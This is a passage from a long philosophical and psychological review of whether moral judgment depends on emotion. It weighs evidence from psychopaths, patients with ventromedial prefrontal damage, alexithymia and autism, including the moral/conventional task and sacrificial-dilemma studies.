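# What psychopathy, prefrontal brain damage, alexithymia and autism show about whether moral judgment needs emotion

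## What would it mean for moral judgment to need emotion?

A moral judgment is a judgment that an action, a person or an institution is morally right or wrong. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether moral judgment depends on emotion. More recently, psychologists and neuroscientists have brought evidence from people whose emotions work differently from most people's: psychopaths, patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain, people who struggle to tell what they feel, and autistic people. Most of them can say that hitting or stealing is wrong, but it is unclear whether all of them are making a moral judgment when they say so.

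Psychopaths pose the puzzle most clearly. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason*, describes people who know that others approve of helping and condemn deceit, and who use this knowledge to appear honest. She also cites an interview in which a man recounted kidnapping, raping and killing a woman, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared such people to the colour-blind. A colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and never get it wrong. In Cleckley's passage, quoted at length in Larsen's *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (2022), the psychopath repeats the right words and has no way of noticing that he does not understand them.

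Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, hold that psychopaths make moral judgments only in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning that they report what other people call wrong. Adina Roskies replies that psychopaths reason differently about moral norms but still have moral concepts, if impaired ones. The two sides have not yet agreed on a criterion for moral judgment that leaves open whether motivation comes with it, and as Wonderly points out, much depends on whether they can.

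People often use "having morals" to cover four different things: knowledge of what society condemns, moral judgment, moral motivation and moral behaviour. Suppose a hotel cleaner finds an envelope of cash under a bed. She knows that most people would condemn keeping it, but a visitor who rejected local morals could know that too. She makes a moral judgment if she herself holds that keeping it would be wrong. Her moral motivation is whatever pull she has towards handing the money in. Motivational internalists think that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation. Her moral behaviour is what she then does. She might keep the cash because her rent is due, even though she judges this wrong and feels the pull to hand it in. Or she might hand it in only because there is a camera in the corridor.

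So a long criminal record is, by itself, weak evidence about a person's moral judgments. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and others seem to blur this distinction between what a person judges and how the person decides to act, as Eggers (2022) argues in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*.

### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgment is made of, or grounded in, emotions or dispositions to feel them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, David Hume traced moral distinctions to the approval or disapproval that a spectator feels on contemplating a character trait or an action. Jesse Prinz, a modern philosopher in Hume's tradition, holds that believing murder to be wrong consists in having a standing disposition to feel bad about it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives rules a larger role.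 He thinks core moral judgments draw on rules against actions that would upset people even without the rules. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that most moral judgments are intuitions set off by flashes of affect, and that the reasons come afterwards.

Rationalists hold that moral judgment ultimately rests on reason and that emotion is not essential to it. For Immanuel Kant, the classic rationalist, moral requirements were requirements of practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do and act accordingly. Jeanette Kennett argues that anyone who judges an act wrong believes she has found a reason against it, so moral agency requires the ability to reflect on one's desires and govern oneself accordingly. *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (Kennett, 2006) concludes that rationalism is perfectly compatible with the evidence from psychopaths. *Moral unreason* (Maibom,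 2005) goes further, arguing that psychopaths' practical reason is itself impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings just as well as sentimentalists can.

Sentimentalists and rationalists both allow a role for reasoning and for feeling, so their dispute is hard to test. Evidence that people reason or feel when they make moral judgments doesn't refute either view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Hume thought that a good deal of reasoning often had to come before the sentiment, and Kennett notes that Kant made "moral feeling" a precondition for being receptive to reason.

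Gerrans and Kennett, in *Is cognitive penetrability the mark of the moral?*, ask more precisely whether the processes behind a moral judgment respond to what the person knows and wants. Visual illusions don't respond in this way, since two equal lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. If moral judgment always worked like that, they say, sentimentalism would be largely vindicated, whereas verdicts that shift with evidence and argument favour rationalism. They also admit that the two views face different risks. Sentimentalists make claims about human psychology, which data can refute. Rationalists also make claims about what *justifies* a verdict, so they can reply that a gut reaction that resists evidence and argument doesn't count as moral. That reply is less convincing if nearly every human verdict is such a reaction.

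### Three ways of needing something

"Moral judgment needs emotion" could mean that emotion is part of a moral judgment, that emotion is needed to produce the judgment, or that people need emotion to learn how to make moral judgments in the first place.

On the constitutive claim, emotion is part of what a moral judgment is. Evidence against it would be a person who sincerely and competently judges something wrong while having no emotion about it and no disposition to have one. Prinz accepts, as Larsen explains, that people often call murder wrong while feeling nothing at that moment, but he denies that someone who would stay unmoved while watching a murder truly believes it is wrong. So a flat bodily response during a questionnaire would not count against his view. He can also say of any apparent counterexample that the person is only mouthing the words, and we lack a criterion for telling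 whether that is so.

The causal claim is that emotion helps produce each moral judgment, whether or not it is part of the judgment itself. An adult who learned morality in the ordinary way, then lost the relevant emotions and still reached the same moral verdicts (the answers in which judgments end, such as "wrong" or "permissible") would count against this claim. Changed verdicts would support it only in part, because they would show that emotion affects some verdicts, not that every verdict requires it.

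The developmental claim is that people need emotion to *acquire* the ability to make moral judgments. The best-known account of how this happens comes from James Blair, a psychologist who studies psychopathy. When a child hurts someone, the victim's distress upsets the child too, and after enough such episodes the child comes to feel bad about the harmful act itself. A child who isn't upset by others' distress doesn't learn to feel this way. Someone whose emotions had been severely reduced since infancy but who still grew up to be a competent moral judge would be strong evidence against the developmental claim. An adult who lost emotion late and kept making moral judgments would not be evidence against it, because they could have acquired the ability while they still had emotion.

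Even a true developmental claim might not help the sentimentalist much. Wonderly reports Maibom's reply that if emotions matter because children learn from reward and punishment, then that kind of learning is a rational ability, and emotion contributes to moral judgment through reason. Eggers makes a related point against Prinz and the philosopher Hanno Sauer, who argue that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment and that moral judgments must therefore consist of them. He objects that emotions could be necessary in many ways. For example, people have to grasp what hurts others to apply rules against harm, and any reasonable rationalist would expect that someone with serious emotional impairments might grasp this badly.

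### What a deficit can prove

Most of this research uses a method from neuropsychology. Researchers look for dissociations, which are cases where a group of people lacks one ability but keeps another. Some stroke patients, for example, understand speech but can barely produce it. This alone is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because speaking might just be harder and so the first to be impaired by any damage. But other patients speak fluently and understand little. Together the two groups form a double dissociation, in which each group lacks the ability the other keeps, and a difference in difficulty can no longer explain the pattern.

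Refuting a claim of need takes less than that, because one person who had no emotion and judged competently would be enough. But nobody has found such a person. The groups in the literature have affective deficits, meaning lasting reductions in some part of their emotions, moods and feelings, rather than a total absence. If someone with weak emotions judges normally, a sentimentalist can say that weak emotions were enough.

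Larsen defends sentimentalism on the grounds that psychopaths' emotions are dulled, not absent. He compares psychopaths to people with poor eyesight, who still see, but less sharply. A moral judgment has a direction (for or against) and a strength, and on his account dulled emotions should affect the strength. A psychopath with faint negative feelings about murder would still call it wrong, so sentimentalists should expect experiments to find normal yes-or-no verdicts. Larsen doubts that a better test case could exist, because people who really cannot process emotion lose basic motivation and sink into a general paralysis.

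The defence is plausible, but unless someone says in advance how much weaker the judgments should be, hardly any normal-looking verdict could count against the theory. Larsen does make one prediction, that psychopaths will consider fewer wrongs serious enough to forbid by law, and he notes that no study had directly tested such differences of degree.

If a person's moral judgment is impaired along with their emotions, we can attribute the impaired judgment to the emotional deficit only if their other abilities are more or less intact, as Gerrans and Kennett say of neuropsychology in general. With psychopaths that is doubtful. They are impulsive, overrate their own abilities, and have trouble changing course when an action stops bringing rewards. Any of these traits might interfere with moral judgment in ways that have little to do with feeling for others.

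### The four groups

**Psychopathy** is a personality construct that combines callousness and shallow affect with manipulative, impulsive and antisocial conduct. The standard instrument for measuring it is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor uses an interview and the person's records to score twenty traits at 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off is 30 in North America and 25 in many European countries, according to Marko Jurjako, Luca Malatesti and John McMillan's introduction to the 2018 *Psychopathy* issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy. Wonderly puts the average person's score at about 4. Four of the twenty traits are affective: lack of remorse, shallow affect, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. Somebody could in principle score 0 on all four and still reach 32.

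Studies of students and the general public mostly use self-report questionnaires instead, which measure psychopathic traits by degree. Results from one method do not automatically apply to the other. Jurjako and his co-editors cite a study of prisoners in which the PCL-R's interpersonal and affective traits, and a self-report measure supposed to capture the same traits, correlated in opposite directions with tests of executive function (planning, attention and self-control). Psychopathy chiefly reduces guilt, fear and affective empathy (responding emotionally to what another person feels), though Larsen rates the evidence for an emotional difference as weak to moderate.

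**Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex** (vmPFC) usually follows a stroke, a tumour or a head injury. The region lies above the eye sockets, and normal social emotions depend on it. Researchers identify these patients by locating the lesion on a brain scan, which requires much less subjective judgment than scoring psychopathy. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that patients have both blunted affect and stronger reactions to events in their surroundings. Those injured as adults typically keep their factual knowledge of social rules but no longer behave appropriately, which is why some authors call them "acquired sociopaths".

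**Alexithymia** is a trait marked by difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is usually measured with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire of twenty statements on topics such as confusion about which emotion one is feeling. Totals run from 20 to 100, and researchers commonly treat 61 or more as alexithymia. Self-report is an awkward way to measure the trait, because people with alexithymia are bad at noticing their own emotions. The trait mainly concerns awareness of emotion, so someone who scores high may still have a racing heart without knowing why.

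**Autism** is a neurodevelopmental condition that begins in early childhood and involves differences in social communication along with restricted or repetitive interests and behaviour. Clinicians diagnose it from a person's developmental history and from observation, since no scan can diagnose it. The capacity most often in question is cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* reports that psychopaths keep this capacity, which makes the two conditions look like candidates for a double dissociation. However, many autistic people also have alexithymia, so unless a study measures alexithymia, researchers cannot tell whether it or autism explains an unusual moral judgment.

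### The sacrificial dilemma

Much of the evidence on all four groups comes from a single kind of test, the sacrificial dilemma. This is a hypothetical case in which harming one person would save several others. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander on a footbridge could save them by pushing a large stranger onto the track. His body would stop the trolley, but he would die. In a milder version, the bystander pulls a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, give the usual labels for the two answers, "utilitarian" for killing one to save more and "deontological" for refusing out of respect for the rule against killing.

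If a feeling of horror stops most people from approving of the push, people with an affective deficit should approve of it more often. The footbridge dilemma makes this easy to test because researchers can count the "yes" answers. But a person may say "yes" out of concern for the five workers or out of indifference to the man on the bridge, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

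## Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

In a sacrificial dilemma, participants only say which option they would approve. In an older test, the moral/conventional task, they also say why an act is wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. Many philosophers believe that psychopaths fail this test and therefore don't really understand morality. Their main evidence is James Blair's 1995 study of twenty offenders.

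### The task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the task in the 1970s and developed it with Larry Nucci and other colleagues. Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that children under about six take "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to bring punishment". If Kohlberg was right, young children should treat all rules alike. Turiel suspected that they already distinguished hurting someone from breaking a custom.

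The researcher describes something a child did and then asks questions about it. These are the typical answers for one moral and one conventional transgression:

| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do this? | No | No |
| How bad is it? | Very bad | A little bad |
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | People don't dress like that at school |

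Both acts count as wrong, so researchers distinguish them mainly by the question about the teacher. They often also ask whether the act would be wrong at another school or in another country. Turiel classifies a judgment as moral if the person thinks the act is wrong whatever the authorities say, and wherever and whenever it happens. He expects people to defend such judgments by pointing to harm, injustice or somebody's rights. Seriousness isn't part of his criterion, but Blair's version of the task relies on it heavily.

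In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Sackris retells Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy. The boy said that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it would hurt someone, but that children could go naked on warm days if the rules permitted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by their fourth birthday, and researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and among autistic children. An adult who failed the task would therefore lack an ability that most four-year-olds have.

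### Blair's twenty offenders

Blair's theory predicted that psychopaths would fail to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He proposed that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism" triggered by a victim's distress. An attacker who sees the victim cry or look frightened becomes upset too, and stops. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a later book by Blair, describes the mechanism as innate and common to many mammals. Blair also used it to explain how children learn morality.

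A child with a working mechanism has a reason not to hit that doesn't depend on what the teacher says. Blair thought the mechanism was faulty in psychopaths, which would leave them with only rules to guide them. They would then regard hitting much as other people regard wearing pyjamas to school, as acceptable once an authority allows it.

Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, a 2022 paper, describes these psychopaths as psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category "Psychopathic Disorder". Blair scored them on the PCL-R from their files, leaving out four of its twenty items. Their adjusted average was 31.6, just above the usual cut-off of 30, but Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that Blair didn't say how many of the ten fell below it. Blair used the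 kind of schoolyard stories that Turiel had used with children.

The other offenders drew the distinction much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths treated moral and conventional transgressions alike. They tended to say that even the conventional breaches would be wrong with permission, whereas Blair had predicted they would say that hitting would be fine with permission. Six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction in the normal way.

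Blair suggested that the psychopaths insisted people must always obey every rule because they wanted to look reformed and be released earlier. But a man who knew how ordinary people answer might have realised that condemning pyjamas at school, even if the teacher allowed them, would make him look odd. The other offenders presumably wanted to get out too, yet they answered normally. Still, manipulativeness is part of psychopathy, so the psychopaths may have tried harder to make a good impression. They could have known the difference between moral and conventional rules and concealed it.

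In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) mentions another possible reading, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones. That would be a strange view of morality, but almost the opposite of thinking that hitting is merely against the rules. Blair's theory fits his data only if the men were exaggerating, which he assumed after seeing the results.

The sample was also very small. Six of the ten men failed, and even in a random sample of psychopathic offenders, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. These men weren't a random sample, as all ten were white and held in a treatment facility.

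By 2005, according to Sackris, researchers were already abandoning the violence inhibition mechanism as an explanation of psychopathy. That year, Blair's *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* reviewed it alongside three competing models, based on frontal lobe damage, trouble adjusting one's responses, and a lack of fear. Blair came to emphasize the amygdala more, a deep brain structure involved in fear and other emotional responses. But a later review of brain-scanning studies, which Sackris cites, found that most showed no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala's structure or activity.

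### Children and adolescents

In a study published in 1997, Blair also gave the task to children with psychopathic tendencies and compared them with children who had other emotional and behavioural problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as similar to those from the adult offenders. This supports his case a little, because a schoolchild has less reason than a detained killer to pretend to be reformed, but the same researcher ran both studies using the same kind of test.

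Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam's 2010 study of adolescents had more mixed results. Levy reports that those who scored high for psychopathic traits on the youth version of the PCL-R could tell which transgressions people call moral and which they call conventional, but couldn't reliably separate the two by whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. He concludes that people can learn about morality by more than one route, though he isn't sure whether what these adolescents had learned counts as *moral* knowledge.

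Sharlene Fernandes and Eyal Aharoni, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe another study of juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits. The offenders accurately distinguished moral violations from breaches of social rules, but they rated the moral violations as less serious than other adolescents did. Fernandes and Aharoni take this to suggest that the offenders did not fully understand moral situations.

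That conclusion seems too strong. A boy could understand what a theft does to its victim and still think it matters less than other people think. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the other adolescents had neither psychopathic traits nor a history of delinquency, and growing up around crime might make theft seem less serious to anyone. Still, the result is roughly what Larsen's version of sentimentalism leads us to expect, since the offenders distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention in the usual way and only their ratings of seriousness were lower.

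### What happens when offenders have to choose

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task to make it harder for prisoners to look good by condemning everything. They told participants that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to sort the acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention. The participants were 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison.

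The offenders' total PCL-R scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some parts of the checklist helped to explain it. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy objects that the instructions made the task easier. The researchers told people that exactly half the acts were moral, which Levy says gave psychopaths a "cognitive scaffold" to lean on in place of moral understanding. But knowing the proportion isn't enough to do well. If five of ten acts are moral, someone who has no idea which ones they are and picks five at random will get five of the ten right on average, no better than tossing a coin for each act.

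The hint would help someone who thought all ten acts were wrong regardless of the rules, but some were worse than others. He could label the five worst "moral" and get a good score. So the forced choice tests whether people can rank the acts, not whether they think a particular act would still be wrong if it were allowed. Blair's psychopaths might have passed this test and still given the same answers on his. But everybody in the 2012 study received the hint, so it could hide a real difference only if it helped the more psychopathic offenders more than the others, for example because the others would have got nearly everything right without it.

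Levy also points to the effect of intelligence, which he says accounted for 54% of the variation in participants' answers. He thinks intelligent psychopaths had picked up the pattern in how other people use moral language. But the task is demanding for anyone, because it requires people to imagine different rules and ask whether an act would still do harm. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that American adults who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Reflectiveness is not the same as IQ, but the result makes it less surprising that intelligent prisoners did better, and we don't need to suppose that psychopaths solve the task in a special way.

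The affective part of the PCL-R gives Levy better support. Offenders who scored higher on it, meaning they were more callous and remorseless, did worse on the task, as Blair's theory predicts. The total score could easily have obscured this effect, because most PCL-R items are about other things, such as lying, impulsiveness and crime. However, the researchers looked at several parts of the checklist, so an effect that appears in some parts but not in the total may be due to chance, and it needs to be replicated in a new group of offenders.

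Levy's best objection is that the task may not have measured participants' own moral judgments. Blair had asked his participants whether an act would be wrong without the rules. On Levy's reading, Aharoni and his colleagues asked whether *most people* would think it wrong. A psychopath might answer that question by reporting other people's moral views without sharing them, just as Cleckley's colour-blind man knows that people call ripe tomatoes red.

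Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl addressed this problem in a 2014 follow-up, *What's wrong?* They noted that the traditional task mixes up what a person endorses with what the person knows about society's standards, and they tried to separate the two. Sackris lists the follow-up among the studies that failed to reproduce Blair's result. If Sackris is right, the study counts against Levy's prediction that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone. It doesn't refute the prediction, because prisoners can also misreport their own opinions.

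*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of people outside prison in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves.

### Does the task measure moral judgment?

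All of this assumes that people who pass the task are making moral judgments, and that emotion might be involved. Shaun Nichols thinks it is, and that the task separates rules backed by feelings from rules that aren't, whether or not anyone gets hurt. To test this, he asked people about a man at a dinner party who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Participants treated this more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas to school, and many said it would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. People who were easily disgusted were especially likely to say so.

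Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and added a question about whether Bill's behaviour had negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% said it had, and these people were more likely to think the hosts' permission made no difference. In another experiment, the researchers measured disgust sensitivity two weeks before asking about the disgusting acts. This time it did not correlate with whether people thought the acts would be wrong under different social norms, but beliefs about harm did.

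This makes it harder to use the task as evidence that moral judgment needs emotion. If people pass the task by recognising harm, a psychopath could pass by knowing that a punch hurts, without being upset by it. Blair's data are also a problem for Nichols's theory. If strong feelings are what make a rule seem independent of authority, people with weak feelings should treat fewer rules that way, but Blair's psychopaths treated more.

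Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and three colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2007. According to Turiel's theory, people who think an act is wrong because it harms someone will also think it is wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say. But nearly all the evidence came from schoolyard stories. When Kelly and his colleagues asked about adult matters such as whipping and slavery, the answers often didn't fit this pattern. Someone might think, for instance, that whipping a sailor is cruel today but was acceptable centuries ago, when the law allowed it. That person is thinking about harm, yet by Turiel's criterion the judgment is conventional. Daniel Fessler and colleagues later found in seven societies that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away.

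Turiel's defenders have several answers. The philosopher Victor Kumar says the features only have to go together in most cases, as the typical features of a natural category do, so a few exceptions don't matter. Royzman and his colleagues suggest that mixed answers may come from poor reasoning about imaginary situations. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, replying to Fessler's group in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, hold that harm alone isn't enough to make a transgression moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether the task identifies moral judgments at all.

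Blair gave both groups the same stories, so a real difference between them would need explaining even if the task doesn't define morality. But the explanation might have little to do with moral concepts. The philosopher David Shoemaker draws attention to a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who chose moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious. Ordinary children then no longer separated the two kinds. If that finding is sound, a person could "fail" Blair's version just by having unusual views about how serious various acts are. A single conference paper is limited evidence, but it does suggest a simple reading of the psychopaths' answers, in which they said that everything was serious and their other answers followed from that.

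### How much philosophers built on it

Philosophers have used Blair's study to support different positions. Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate*, cites it as evidence that "emotional deficits result in moral blindness", which fits his sentimentalism. Nichols used the same idea against rationalism. Others used it to defend motivational internalism. Psychopaths who call murder wrong but feel no motivation to avoid it look like counterexamples to internalism, but they aren't if they don't make real moral judgments.

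Sackris reports that Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths complained in 2017 that philosophers had been especially drawn to Blair's work without good reason. Sackris counted 1,830 citations of the 1995 study on Google Scholar. Of the works citing it since 2010, 769 contained the word "philosophy". This is a crude measure, and some of those works criticise Blair, but it is a lot of attention for a finding that depends on six men.

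Later evidence mostly counts against a serious deficit. In a 2013 survey of the moral/conventional task and five other tests, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments seem subtle. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the forced-choice study, so the survey's conclusion isn't entirely independent. In 2020 Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research and found clinically diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments. Nobody appears to have repeated Blair's original procedure with a larger group of psychopaths since then.

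Sackris goes further and overstates the case, saying that attempts to replicate Blair "have failed without exception". In one study he lists, by Dolan and Fullam, adolescents with psychopathic traits had trouble with authority. Another, by Maaike Cima and colleagues, used moral dilemmas, so it couldn't have replicated a result about conventions. He also describes a 2016 experiment by Samantha Fede and colleagues in which psychopaths were more likely than other people to label words for wrong acts, such as stealing, "not wrong". It seems fairer to say that most studies find no general inability, and that a few find smaller differences which don't all point the same way.

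Sackris explains the missing deficit by arguing that the brain has no special system for moral judgment, only general abilities that we also apply to non-moral questions. If so, he says, an injury or disorder could hardly disable moral judgment and leave everything else intact. But moral judgment could be selectively impaired even without a dedicated system. Someone who never noticed other people's distress could reason normally and still make worse moral judgments, because he would lack information that matters far more for deciding whether a joke was cruel than for choosing a bicycle.

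Kumar takes the middle position that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments". This view fits the mixed results quite well, but it would also fit almost any other mixed results.

Levy thinks psychopaths may deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires. He calls this the argument from content, because it depends on what a wrongdoer intends. Suppose a man has learned that hitting is forbidden the way most of us learn parking regulations, without properly appreciating what it is like to be hurt. When he hits someone, he intends to break a rule, and perhaps to cause some harm, but he doesn't intend the harm as the rest of us understand it. Levy says the man's punch therefore expresses less ill will than the same punch from someone who understands that harm.

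Levy adds a separate argument about harm to *persons*. He says that intending such harm requires understanding what a person is and why persons are valuable. He thinks this understanding depends on "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past and the future, which psychopaths find difficult. But his argument works only if they are almost unable to do it. A psychopath who threatens a witness seems to understand well enough that the witness has a future and cares what happens in it.

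## How does damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in adulthood change moral verdicts?

Damage low in the frontal lobes can change a person's character. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe patients from a 1975 publication by Blumer and Benson who became apathetic, irritable and brash, and whose decisions often wrecked their careers and relationships. Standard tests found little or no intellectual deficit that could explain the change. Unlike psychopaths or people injured in childhood, people injured as adults learned morality while their emotions were still normal, so a failure to learn it can't explain any change in their verdicts.

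### What the patients have lost

In the best-known study of such patients' moral verdicts, *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. Four had suffered a burst aneurysm, and surgeons had removed tumours from the other two. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Two had poor memories and one did badly on tests of executive function, but otherwise their scores were normal. Adina Roskies uses such patients to argue against motivational internalism, because they still know the norms they grew up with.

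The six patients' emotions were far from normal. All six sweated less than other people (a weak skin-conductance response) when they saw pictures of mutilations, social disasters and nudes. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses used interviews and reports from relatives to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. Five had severe impairments in all three, and the sixth had moderate impairments in empathy and embarrassment and a mild one in guilt. In Ciaramelli, Sperotto and colleagues' *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces interpersonal disgust* (2012), ten vmPFC patients also showed less disgust towards unsavoury strangers than people usually do.

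But these patients still have emotions, and many of them lose their temper easily. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration.

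### The fifty scenarios

The researchers compared the six patients with twelve healthy people and with twelve people whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to matter for emotion. Everyone read 50 short scenarios, most of them moral, adapted from earlier work by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Each ended with a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?", and "yes" always meant taking the proposed action.

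| Type of scenario | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Steering a harvester to the side with more turnips |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Keeping the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Leaving a bleeding hiker by the road to protect your car seats |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Shooting a dying crewman so that the rest of a submarine's crew have enough oxygen |

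In personal scenarios, the act usually does serious, direct harm to someone. If aversion to such acts shapes the verdict, the patients should differ from other people only in these scenarios. If emotion merely follows the verdict, they should judge every scenario as other people do.

The patients' answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group or the brain-damaged comparison group. On the personal scenarios, their odds of saying yes were 2.81 times the healthy group's and 3.30 times the brain-damaged comparison group's.

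The researchers then divided the personal scenarios by how the comparison groups had answered. The comparison participants had all said no to eight of them, except for one person on one scenario. The patients also said no to all eight, although somebody with no moral restraint might well have agreed to leave the hiker by the road.

The whole difference came from the thirteen high-conflict scenarios. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the brain-damaged comparison group. The odds ratio would be about 4.70 if the patients said yes 70% of the time and healthy people said yes a third of the time. In each of the thirteen scenarios, the share who said yes was larger among the patients than in either comparison group.

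That result is remarkably consistent for six people, although the comparison with the healthy group only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.05). It supports the causal claim only for some verdicts, because the patients gave the ordinary verdict on most questions despite their severely reduced guilt and empathy. Impulsiveness is a poor explanation, because impulsive patients should also have said yes to some of the low-conflict scenarios.

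### Were the extra "yes" answers utilitarian?

Koenigs and colleagues described the patients' verdicts as abnormally utilitarian. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios didn't offer a utilitarian option. Keeping a stranger's cash, for example, benefits only the person who keeps it. They asked five professional moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option in only 45% of the impersonal scenarios and 48% of the personal ones. Only eight of the thirteen high-conflict scenarios were pure cases of this choice, along with two of the low-conflict ones.

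In a reply printed with the objection, Koenigs and colleagues re-analysed their data using the philosophers' classification. In the 15 scenarios with a utilitarian option, the patients chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for the healthy group and 49% for the brain-damaged comparison group. In nine other scenarios, which set self-interest against duty, the patients approved of the selfish act 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the healthy group and 10% for the brain-damaged comparison group. These differences were not significant.

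The percentages imply that the 15 scenarios in the re-analysis include five impersonal ones and the two low-conflict ones. The patients had answered both types normally in the original study, which made a difference harder to find, but the difference remained. So the patients did approve more often than other people of harming one person to save others, but they were no readier to harm someone for their own benefit. This doesn't settle whether they are utilitarians in any deeper sense.

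Kahane and Shackel's other objection is harder to answer. Ten healthy people had rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal acts averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0, but the ratings for the low-conflict and high-conflict acts did not differ significantly. If the patients approved of smothering a baby to save a group because the idea upset them too little, they should also have approved of abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it, but they didn't.

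Koenigs and colleagues replied that the acts in the low-conflict scenarios are plainly wrong, so the patients could reject them using rules they had learned, such as the rule against harming others for selfish reasons. In the high-conflict scenarios the right answer is unclear, and they think emotion normally helps people decide.

That answers about half of the objection, because it explains why the patients refused to abandon the baby. But it doesn't explain why patients who rely on rules would set aside another familiar rule, the one against killing babies, when other lives are at stake. It seems quite likely that an emotion changes the verdict only when there are serious reasons on both sides, but the ratings can't confirm this because they came from healthy people who weren't making the decisions.

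### Other patients, and some of the same ones

*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven vmPFC patients with twelve healthy people in Italy on the same types of dilemma. The patients accepted personal violations more often and more quickly, but answered the impersonal and non-moral dilemmas normally. Their speed fits the idea that they lacked something that usually makes people hesitate. Kahane and Shackel's criticism of Greene's scenarios also applies to this study.

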